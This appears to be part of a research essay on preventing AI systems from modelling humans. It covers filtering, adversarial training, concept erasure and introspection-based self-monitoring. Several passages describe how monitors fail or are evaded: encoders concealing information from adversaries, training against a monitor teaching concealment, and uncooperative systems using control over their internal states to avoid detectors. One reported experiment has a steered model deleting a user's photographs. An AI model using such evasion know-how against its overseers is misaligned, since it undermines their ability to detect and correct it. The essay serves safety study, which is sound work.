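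Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to make such inferences in situations that matter for safety. Their results were unreliable, and they had built each dataset to contain one clear pattern, whereas ordinary text contains many patterns and much irrelevant material. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where they compared the two, and today's models are far more capable than either. Filters will probably give less protection as learners improve, as Christiano warned about hiding facts in general.

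### Why people are harder to filter than biology

Two other teams had removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into harmful behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of the documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests.

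Some information about people is concentrated in particular documents, such as psychology textbooks, biographies and advice on negotiation, which a developer could delete in much the same way as virology papers. But evidence about what people find convincing, or where their attention slips, appears in almost everything they write, including mathematics. A filter for terms that reveal human reasoning would have to include words like "clearly" and "obviously", so it would delete a large share of mathematical proofs.

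Habits also recur far more often than most technical facts. In the quadratics example, each of A's solutions supplies about 0.77 bits of evidence that A wrote it rather than B. If A wrote 10,000 solutions and a filter deleted 99 percent of them, the filter would remove nearly all of the algebra, but the remaining 100 solutions would still supply about 77 bits, far more than anyone needs to tell A from B.

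It is also unclear what a filter for human information should look for. O'Brien and colleagues could use an existing collection of biology documents and test questions, which had cost more than $200,000 to produce with experts' help. Nobody has an equivalent for human reasoning, and experts might not agree on which lines of a proof reveal something about its author.

A developer could instead admit only material that passes a strict test, such as problems generated by a program and proofs found by automatic search. This avoids having to recognise human information in all its forms, and would probably keep out most of it. But it also excludes human reasoning traces, so the system would no longer learn from demonstrators. A developer who wants a system to learn from mathematicians' reasoning has to include their work and try to remove the unwanted information later.

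### Training against an adversary

In the 2021 conversation, Garrabrant compared a method of this kind to keeping race out of credit scoring. A lender wants a network to score applicants without taking their race into account. Leaving race out of the application form isn't enough, because other details can reveal it. So the engineers check whether they can work out an applicant's race from the network's last layer, which it uses to calculate the score. If they can, they train the network until they can't. Garrabrant wanted something "like that, but for thinking about humans", and added that it would have to be much better.

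The usual way to do this is adversarial training, which sets two networks against each other. An encoder, h, turns an input x into an internal representation. A classifier, c, uses the representation to predict the thing the developer cares about, y, such as whether an applicant will repay. An adversary, a, uses the same representation to predict the attribute that should be hidden, z. The adversary trains to reduce its own error:

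$$\min_{a}\; L\big(a(h(x)),\,z\big)$$

The encoder and classifier train to reduce the error on the main task while increasing the adversary's error:

$$\min_{h,\,c}\; L\big(c(h(x)),\,y\big)-\lambda\, L\big(a(h(x)),\,z\big)$$

L measures error, and λ sets the weight of hiding the attribute relative to doing the task. If training succeeds, the adversary does no better than chance because the representation no longer contains anything it can use to predict the attribute.

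Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested whether demographic information had been removed from a network's representations. They trained small networks on Twitter posts to predict labels such as whether the writer had used a happy or a sad emoji. The attributes to hide were the writer's race, gender and age, each reduced to two groups of equal size, so random guessing would be right half the time. After training, they froze the encoder and trained a new network, the attacker, to recover the attribute from the encoder's representations.

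| Main task | Hidden attribute | Attacker's accuracy without adversarial training | Attacker's accuracy after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Whether the post mentions another user | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Whether the post mentions another user | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Whether the post mentions another user | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The first column of results shows that the networks had encoded information about the writers without being trained to, even though neither task was correlated with the attributes in this data. The race labels were estimated from the writer's location and wording, which makes race unusually easy to detect from text here.

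The second column shows that adversarial training removed only part of the information. In the emoji experiment, the adversary's accuracy fell to 49 percent, so a developer watching the training would have concluded that the attribute was gone. But the attacker, which had the same design as the adversary and trained on the same posts, reached 56 percent, and 59.7 percent on posts that neither network had seen.

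A likely reason is that the adversary has to learn from an encoder that keeps changing, while the attacker trains on a fixed one. The encoder can succeed by changing how it represents the information faster than the adversary can adapt. Elazar and Goldberg also found evidence that rare words were partly responsible, since they appeared too few times in training for the encoder to learn to disguise them.

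Strengthening the adversary by making it larger, giving it more weight, or using several at once did not remove all the information, and no setting worked best for every attribute. In the emoji experiment, five adversaries together reduced the attacker's accuracy to 54.8 percent, but with ten the network could no longer learn the main task.

By Fano's inequality, an accuracy of 56 percent implies at least 0.01 bits per post, compared with 0.06 bits before adversarial training. But if the attacker's errors were independent and equally common in both groups, a majority vote over 100 posts by one person would be right about 89 percent of the time, and a demonstrator's work would give an attacker many more than 100 samples.

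### Erasing a concept exactly

Concept erasure can remove information about a label, such as which demonstrator wrote a solution, by direct calculation instead of adversarial training. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) covers linear predictors, which multiply each number in a model's internal state by a fixed weight and add up the results. It proves that these predictors can learn nothing useful about a label exactly when the average internal state is the same for every value of the label. A method that makes the averages equal therefore defeats all linear predictors, and this guarantee does not depend on how well an adversary was trained.

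LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the internal state as little as possible:

$$r(x)=x-W^{+}PW\,(x-\mathbb{E}[X])$$

Here x is the internal state and E[X] is its average over all the data. W rescales the state so that its components are uncorrelated and vary equally. P keeps only the part that is correlated with the label, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. LEACE then subtracts the result from the original state. If there are two demonstrators, the subtracted part lies along a single direction, so LEACE leaves nearly everything else in the state unchanged.

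LEACE reduces what Xu and colleagues call usable information to zero for linear readers, but nonlinear readers can still extract information, just as Wentworth's radio device leaked despite zero correlation. If one number in the internal state is always 0 for author A and equally likely to be −1 or 1 for author B, LEACE leaves it unchanged, but its square still identifies the author. Belrose and colleagues suggest that nonlinear methods may be unnecessary because networks seem to store many features linearly, and they apply LEACE at every layer in turn. But a network's later layers are nonlinear, so they could still compute the square.

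Even for linear readers, the guarantee covers only certain measures of error, including the surprise that language models are trained to reduce. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still rank people correctly after erasure. For example, suppose the number is always 0 for A, while for B it is −1 in nine cases out of ten and 9 in the tenth. The averages are again equal. But if A and B wrote equally many solutions, guessing B whenever the number is below −0.5 and A otherwise gives the right author 95 percent of the time.

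The main concern of *Erasing the Wrong Thing* is more relevant to demonstrations. LEACE equalises averages over all the data, but differences can remain within each class of task. Suppose the number is 1 for A and −1 for B on easy equations, and the reverse on hard ones. If both people solve as many easy equations as hard ones, their overall averages are equal, but anyone who sees the number and knows that the equation was easy can still tell with certainty who solved it. The definition of leakage conditions on the task, so by that definition LEACE would have removed nothing. Requiring equal averages within each class would fix this, which is practical for a few broad classes but hardly for thousands of different problems with a few solutions each.

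Erasure can also remove too much. If A is right more often than B, the features that distinguish A's work partly reflect how to be right. A newer method, SPLINCE, erases the label while preserving the correlation between the internal state and the main task. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) derives both LEACE and SPLINCE from a common set of constraints. It contrasts them with RLACE, an earlier method in which a linear predictor and a linear eraser compete, as in adversarial training. SPLINCE removes less information useful for the main task than LEACE does, but it gives the same protection, which holds only against linear readers. Other methods aim for full statistical independence between the internal state and the label. This would protect against every reader, but no test can confirm in general that a method has achieved it.

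All of these methods need a label that varies. Erasing every trace of whether A or B wrote a solution would still leave every habit that A and B share.

### Changing what a model learns from the same data

Two techniques introduced in 2025 leave the data unchanged and are meant to keep a pretrained model from learning an unwanted trait from it during fine-tuning.

Inoculation prompting adds to the training examples an instruction to show the unwanted trait. In one demonstration, a model was trained on answers in Spanish and in all capital letters, with an instruction saying that it always speaks Spanish. Without the instruction, the trained model mostly answered in English but still used capitals. The proposed explanation is that the instruction already accounts for the Spanish, so training does little to change the model's usual language. The technique also reduced the spread of harmful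 behaviour from narrow training and some transfer of hidden traits between models.

For demonstrators, the instruction might be "this person skips the final check". Suppose a model assigns a skipped check a probability of 40 percent without the instruction and 85 percent with it. When the demonstrator does skip the check, the instruction lowers the loss from 1.3 bits to 0.2, so training has much less to correct. The developer would leave out the instruction when using the model.

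This could keep a habit out of the model's ordinary behaviour, but the model would still know about it. The instruction works only if the model already understands what it means for a person to skip a check, so it wouldn't help a STEM AI with no knowledge of people. Training under the instruction may also teach the model more about how people skip checks. The developer has to know about the habit in advance, and as with other training under a special instruction, earlier fine-tuning may weaken the separation.

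Concept ablation fine-tuning works on the model's internal state instead. Researchers first use interpretability tools to find directions that represent an unwanted concept. They remove those directions throughout fine-tuning, so the model has to learn to fit the examples without relying on them. They stop removing them once training is over. In tests on models that had become broadly harmful after narrow training, this greatly reduced harmful answers while preserving performance on the training task.

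Concept ablation might help prevent the persona shifts that narrow training can cause. If terse proofs pushed a model towards the character of an impatient person, a developer could block the direction for impatience and let the model learn only terseness. But the developer has to find the direction first, and wouldn't know to look for a habit that nobody has noticed. The model also keeps whatever it knew about impatient people before fine-tuning. Neither technique would therefore satisfy Kumar and Garrabrant, who wanted a system to lack knowledge of its reviewers. They better suit a developer who accepts that a model knows about people but doesn't want it to behave like them in certain ways.

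### An adversary that already knows about people

Garrabrant's credit-scoring idea is harder to apply to human nature as a whole than to race. A comment under Christiano's 2021 post on hiding information describes these designs as a game in which an adversary tries to extract facts about the forbidden subject from a model's intermediate states, and training changes the model until the adversary fails. The game works only if the adversary doesn't already know the facts, because otherwise nobody can tell whether it got them from the model.

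In the credit example, race varies from one applicant to the next, so an adversary has to look at the network's internal state to guess it. The same is true for guessing whether A or B wrote a solution. But if the adversary is asked whether people tend to skip the final check when they are tired, the answer is the same every time. An adversary that has learned to say "yes" will be right regardless of how much information about people the model contains.

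An adversary that already knows the relevant facts about humans gains nothing from access to the model, so comparing its performance with and without access would show zero leakage even if the model perfectly simulated a person. Mutual information avoids this problem in theory by treating those facts as random, but estimating it directly would require developers to repeat the whole training process in worlds where humans were different.

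One option discussed in the comment is to give the adversary too little time or computing power to learn the facts independently. But the model could easily hide what it learns about people from a weak adversary by storing the information in a form the adversary can't decode. Elazar and Goldberg's encoders did something similar even though their adversary was as powerful as the later attacker.

A reply to the comment suggests looking for designs that forget a fact no matter how often someone repeats it, and links to *Policy restrictions and Secret keeping AI*. In that essay, a policy gives the probability of each action in each possible world, and the designer chooses the best policy from a restricted set. One could, for example, allow only policies that act identically in any two worlds that differ only in what people are like. This would use imagined worlds in place of the impossible reruns.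 But the designer would have to describe those worlds, including how people might have been different, and restricting actions wouldn't by itself stop the system from modelling people internally.

Developers can use real data to detect some habits common to all the human players in a game like Go, where a system can learn without human examples. They could label each internal state by whether the model had learned from people or from its own games, and see how well an adversary can predict the label. The result would mix those habits with other differences between the two kinds of training.

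Small experiments with artificial demonstrators could test the removal methods. Researchers could write programs that solve equations, give all the programs in one run the same randomly chosen habit, and change the habit between runs. The adversary wouldn't be given the habit, so its success at identifying it would measure what the trained model had retained. Such an experiment would show whether a method can remove a habit that every demonstrator shares, at least when the habit is simple enough to write into a program.

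## Whether a system can monitor itself to suppress leakage

Filtering and erasure leave some information about the demonstrators in the trained system, so developers would also want to prevent what remains from doing harm. Garrabrant's reply to Hobson took this approach but did not say how a system would monitor itself. At other points in the conversation, Garrabrant imagined people running the system, observing it carefully and making sure that it wasn't reasoning about humans. Having the system monitor itself instead could mean several things.

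A run-time check could inspect the system's computation while it works and stop or redirect any human modelling. In Arbital's version for the behaviorist genie, the system would use an approved class of simpler models for any problem that might become a problem about minds. It might treat its programmers as a special case, modelling them well enough to capture some of their intentions but not well enough to manipulate them.

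Another approach is to penalize the system during training according to how much its internal representations have to do with people. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* describes versions of IDA that resemble both approaches. In one, a person helped by the previous version of the model regularly inspects the current version with transparency tools. In the other, the inspection result becomes part of the training objective. Both come close to a system monitoring itself, although the inspectors look for deception and other catastrophic behaviour rather than human modelling.

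The simplest possibility is an instruction, such as telling a language model not to think about people while it does algebra.

A training penalty might reduce what the system encodes about its demonstrators. A run-time check or an instruction doesn't change the weights, so it can only limit how the system uses the information already in them. That limit might have been enough for Garrabrant, who only wanted to keep the side channels from interfering.

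In any of these forms, the case for self-monitoring needs four premises:

1. The system can recognise human modelling in its own computation.
2. It can then stop the modelling or replace it with something harmless.
3. Doing so leaves it able to solve its problems.
4. All of this remains true as the system becomes more capable.

### How little a detector needs to know

A detector has to contain some information about what it detects, so a system that can tell when it has begun to model people already has some kind of model of them.

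The detector itself can be very small. If a model's internal state has 4,096 numbers, a linear probe needs one weight for each and a constant, which take up about 8 kilobytes. Nobody could learn how to deceive a mathematician from those weights. But the probe can be this small only because it picks out a pattern that the model has already formed. If the system had no concept of a person, the probe would have nothing to pick out.

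Developers could instead put the detector in a separate system that contains information about people. However, its alarms would leak information to the first system if that system learned from them. An alarm that goes off at one step in a hundred carries up to 0.08 bits per step, or about 80,000 bits over a million steps, about what the detector classifies as human. This is a problem if the alarm is used as a training penalty, but much less of one if it is used for a check that never changes the weights.

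A detector would not need the concept of a person if it recognised only what the system is allowed to do. Hubinger mentions a similar safeguard for another proposal, which is to train an agent to halt when its situation is too unlike its training. But such an agent could halt when it meets new mathematics, which is also unlike the training data, and fail to halt when it repeats a habit copied from the demonstrators, because that habit is familiar.

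### Reporting a planted concept

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether Claude models can recognise a concept planted in their own computation. Lindsey recorded the models' internal states as they prepared to talk about a word such as "bread", then subtracted the average state for other words to get a steering vector for that word. In a later conversation, Lindsey added this vector to the model's internal state, told the model that researchers might inject a "thought" in this way, and asked whether it detected one. A model succeeded only if it answered yes, named the concept, and reported the injection before using the word.

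Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 percent of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, the ordinary production models never claimed to detect one. Some of the failures would be serious in a monitor. In one trial with the vector for "ocean" added, the answer denied any injected thought and continued, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." In another, the model reported an injection only after it had written "amphitheaters", which is too late for a check meant to act before the output. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had detected the concept.

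Models may register more than they report. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar et al., 2026) traced the detection of injected vectors in Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, to two groups of internal features. One group promotes the default answer that nothing has happened, and the other responds to injected vectors and suppresses the first. Removing the internal direction associated with refusing requests raised detection from 10.8 to 63.8 percent and false alarms from zero to 7.3 percent. Training one additional vector raised detection by 75 percentage points on concepts not used in its training, without increasing false alarms.

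*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in a Qwen model with about 32 billion parameters. The model's answers denied the injections, but its internal states showed clear signs of them. A document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised the model's sensitivity from 0.3 to 39.9 percent and its false alarms by only 0.6 percentage points. Even then, the concepts the researchers recovered shared only 1.05 bits of information with the nine they had injected, whereas perfect identification would give 3.17 bits.

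A system that only imitates its demonstrators might lack this ability. Macar and colleagues tested OLMo, an open model whose developers released a copy from each stage of training. The model could tell injected trials from clean ones only after the stage that trains it to prefer one response over another. Supervised fine-tuning, a form of imitation learning, did not produce the ability, even when the researchers used only the preferred responses. Preference training might supply it, but often brings in more human judgement.

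In November 2026, a larger experiment reported in *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) found almost no self-report. Ferrara added a direction that other researchers had identified with pain to the internal states of three open models. The largest, Qwen2.5-32B, never named the pain in 2,880 trials. Yet the direction changed its behaviour. When it had to choose between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80 to 83 percent of trials, compared with 16 to 29 percent under a direction for sadness. A probe distinguished pain from sadness with 98 to 100 percent accuracy. In the two smaller models, a trained add-on learned to report the state correctly on every new task.

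Simply asking a system about itself is therefore an unreliable way to monitor it. A probe or a trained reporter inside the system would do better, and Garrabrant's remark allows for either. But such a component may need examples of what it is supposed to report. Ferrara's reporter generalised poorly and labelled many new states as "nothing". *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) describes a detector that generalised better. On directions absent from its training, it separated steered from unsteered runs by 5.15 standard deviations, enough for over 99 percent accuracy. One reason may be that detecting a change is easier than identifying what changed.

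### From planted concepts to human modelling

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, also found that models are better at noticing that something has happened than at identifying it. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested whether models can distinguish a change to their internal state from a strange prompt. In some trials, they injected nothing and instead told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B had both reproduced Lindsey's pattern, but they often classified these trials as injections too. When the researchers let the models answer that the text had been manipulated, Llama performed near chance and Qwen strongly favoured the answer that nothing had happened.

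Internal changes can still influence a model's report directly. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) held the visible text fixed and varied only the injection and its position. It identified internal components that affect whether a model reports an injection and where the model locates it.

Singh and colleagues argue that accurate reports wouldn't prove that a model represents its own states. A simple rule that announced an intervention whenever the internal state grew unusually large could pass the same test. This matters for the study of introspection, but such a rule could still work well as a monitor. The bigger problem for monitoring is that the rule would detect only unusual states.

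A habit learned from demonstrations is normal for the system that learned it. If every demonstrator skipped the final check, the system will normally skip it too, and a detector of unusual states would be more likely to go off when the system did the check than when it skipped it.

Another of Lindsey's experiments suggests how a model might justify such a habit. Lindsey put an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's answer and then asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually answered that the word was an accident. It did so less often when Lindsey had added the vector for "bread" to its state before the word appeared, and it sometimes made up a reason for the word. Habits from training are already part of the state that produces an answer. If asked whether it skipped a step because of its demonstrators or because of the algebra, a system might therefore give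 a plausible mathematical reason.

Models also describe their routine calculations poorly. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) cites a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly through an internal mechanism for sums near 92, but described different steps. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) similarly distinguishes processing that can be described and deliberately controlled from processing that runs automatically. Practised algebra and the habits that come with it seem more likely to be automatic.

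Li and colleagues tested how much of its internal state a model can report. They chose a direction in the state of Llama 3.1 8B, labelled sentences by where the model's state fell along it, and asked the model to label new sentences. The model did best on a direction related to morality and worst on directions that explained little of the variation in its states. The researchers concluded that a model can monitor only a small part of its own activity.

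Singh and colleagues doubt that the test shows even that much, because a classifier that saw only the input did as well as the model. When they used a direction with no clear meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the more common label. If their explanation is right, the model was relying on what the sentences were about. That would help little against leakage, because a page of algebra can reveal things about its writer without being about people.

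Detecting a planted concept is much easier than the task a self-monitoring system would face. A planted concept is one vector with a known meaning, and researchers add it where it doesn't belong, at a strength they chose because it works. A self-monitoring system would have to notice when it is anticipating a reader's objections, which happens over many steps and is a normal part of writing a proof. Such anticipation also comes in degrees, and researchers might disagree about when it counts as human modelling.

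A closer test could use a model of humans that emerged in training on its own. For example, Karvonen's chess network learned to represent players' skill without any labels. Researchers could look for a similar representation in a language model that plays chess, then test whether the model can report when it is predicting a weak player's moves.

### Telling a system not to think about people

Telling a model not to think about something has some effect. Lindsey asked models to write out a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". The models' internal state matched the word's vector less closely when they were told not to think about it, but in most models the match was still closer than for words the prompt hadn't mentioned. In Opus 4.1, the match faded to the level of those other words by the final layer.

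Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, tested 17 kinds of forbidden content, including weapons, privacy and self-harm. Llama 3.1 8B never mentioned a concept it was told to avoid, but did so 10 percent of the time when the prompt left the concept out. Probes still found the forbidden concept in the model's internal state, much more strongly than when the prompt left it out but less strongly than when the prompt asked for it. The text also moved slightly towards the forbidden subject. For example, models told not to mention self-harm often wrote about crisis management and safety planning.

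The shift in the text was small, and part of the internal effect probably comes from the instruction itself, which has to name or describe the concept. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) likewise notes that a model has to represent a concept to follow an instruction not to mention it. An instruction to ignore people would therefore introduce the concept of people into every algebra problem, when it might otherwise have been absent. The instruction would also be useless to a STEM AI that had no concept of people.

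Li and colleagues also tested whether models could change their internal states on request. After seeing labelled examples, a model had to move its state towards one of the labels. Models could do this fairly well when they wrote their own sentence, but the effect was much smaller when the sentence was fixed. Singh and colleagues reply that the results may show only that models can choose what to write about. Even real control over the measured direction would not prove that human modelling had stopped, because the system could still be using some other means to predict how readers will react.

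Penalizing leakage during training can also backfire, because training against a monitor can teach a system to conceal what the monitor is meant to detect. In a mild example, Elazar and Goldberg's encoders kept some of the information they were trained to remove, even though the adversary used in training could not detect it.

### What a check might miss

Even after a check detects that a system is modelling people, stopping it is hard because the system may build a substitute for the model, as in Yudkowsky's basement example. Suppose a check blocks every component of a STEM AI that represents a person. The AI could still learn a score for how "finished" a proof looks, and if it learned the score from proofs that people had accepted, the score would predict what reviewers approve of.

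Information about people improves the system's predictions, so imitation training rewards any such substitute that supplies the same information, whatever the substitute represents. This pressure is weaker if developers add the check after training, when the weights no longer change.

According to Arbital, the check must recognise every attempt to model a human, including attempts to model something else that humans have partly affected, which covers a great deal of science. For example, predicting atmospheric carbon dioxide requires knowing future emissions, which depend on what people decide to do. A restricted system could take the emissions as given numbers and do only the physics. Such a boundary is harder to find in a mathematician's proof, where human choices affect the notation, the order of the steps and what the author leaves out. A check would therefore either raise alarms constantly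 or miss the leakage.

A check on the system's computation also doesn't cover other systems it builds. Hubinger calls this a general problem for safety guarantees but thinks it is especially serious for STEM AI. For example, a system might write a program that searches for proofs and train it on a library of human proofs. The program could learn about mathematicians even if the original system's computation contained only algebra. Arbital's design would therefore need to screen every subprogram and every change the system makes to itself, including any change that would remove the check.

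### The cost of stopping

A system could often stop modelling humans without getting worse at the task. A system that always predicts the average solver is slightly worse at imitating A and B but can solve quadratics just as well. However, human information can also be useful, as it was for the original AlphaGo's search and for making DeepSeek-R1's reasoning readable.

False alarms could be a bigger problem. Suppose a check with the 7.3 percent false-alarm rate from Macar and colleagues' experiment ran at every step and halted the system at each alarm. If the errors were independent, the system would finish a 100-step proof without a false alarm only about once in 2,000 attempts. If human modelling occurred in one step in a thousand, more than 99 percent of the alarms would be false.

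For the system to have a 90 percent chance of finishing the proof, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.1 percent per step. Lindsey's production models raised no false alarms in 100 trials, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3 percent, which would give the system about a 5 percent chance of finishing. Redirecting the system would disrupt its work less than halting it, provided that the approved replacement could do the same job. A test for human modelling would have to resist loopholes and still pass enough harmless computations to build the whole system from them, as Arbital notes of a test for whether a computation amounts to a person.

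### Monitoring a more capable system

It is unclear whether self-monitoring improves as models become more capable. Lindsey's two strongest models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, did best, but among the others, performance did not closely follow capability. Ferrara's 32-billion-parameter model was no better at reporting pain than the two smaller ones. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that better reasoning can make a model less sensitive to whether its own answers are right, and mentions that DeepSeek-R1 could not tell how long its own reasoning had been. None of these experiments tested today's strongest systems, so they are weak evidence about them.

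In Li and colleagues' tests, larger models had more control over their internal states. Such control would help a cooperative system follow an instruction not to model people, but it would also help an uncooperative system avoid triggering a detector. Greater control would therefore be reassuring only if developers already had good reason to trust the system.

Checking also gets harder as a system becomes more capable, because it can learn more about people from the same clues, as Christiano warned. In Hubinger's version of IDA, a person and the earlier model inspect the new model, and together they are always at least as strong as the team it was trained to imitate. But the new model may turn out stronger than that team, and even if it doesn't, hiding something may be easier than finding it. Regular inspection therefore helps most if it catches a problem before the model has become good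 at hiding it.

### Getting far enough

Garrabrant expected self-monitoring to fail eventually, and hoped only that the system would do something great first. That is a claim about which of two things happens sooner. A simple model shows what developers would have to know to judge it. Let r be the information about people that gets into the system from each demonstration, m the share that the check misses, and L the amount at which the system becomes dangerous. If leakage simply adds up, the number of demonstrations, N, that the system needs before it can do the valuable work must satisfy

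$$N < \frac{L}{m\,r}$$

With no check, m, the share of leakage that gets through, is 1. A check that catches 20 percent of the leakage, matching the detection rate for Opus 4.1, reduces m to 0.8 and lets developers use only 25 percent more demonstrations. One that catches 99 percent would let them use a hundred times as many. An imperfect check can therefore allow many more demonstrations, but only if it misses very little. These figures apply to a check that works during training. A run-time check doesn't reduce what the system has already learned, so developers would instead need to know how often human modelling gets past it and how much harm one failure could do.

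Real leakage wouldn't add up so neatly. A system may learn a habit that all its demonstrators share from the first few hundred solutions and gain little more from the rest, which would make r fall over time. But r may also rise as the system gets better at interpreting clues, and L may fall because a more capable system can do more with what it knows. Nobody has measured L for any system, and its value would depend heavily on the kind of information.

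N depends on what counts as something great. The mathematical systems of 2026 learned from so much human text that they can't show how much a system could achieve with only a little information about people. AlphaGo Zero needed no demonstrations, but winning at Go is not the kind of achievement Garrabrant had in mind.

A system may also get better at predicting people as its skill improves, even if no demonstrations leak anything. The stronger of the two AlphaGo Zero networks predicted professionals' moves slightly better than the weaker one, probably because it had learned more about Go. A check couldn't prevent this without making the system play worse.

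Developers could measure the race on a small scale. They could train a series of models from scratch on increasing numbers of mathematicians' solutions, with and without a check. They could then test each model on solving new problems and on predicting which errors a separate group of reviewers will miss. Comparison models trained on proofs found by automatic search would show how much of the ability to predict missed errors comes from mathematics alone. Garrabrant's hope would have some support at that scale if the models trained on human solutions learned to solve useful problems well before they outperformed the comparison models at predicting missed errors.
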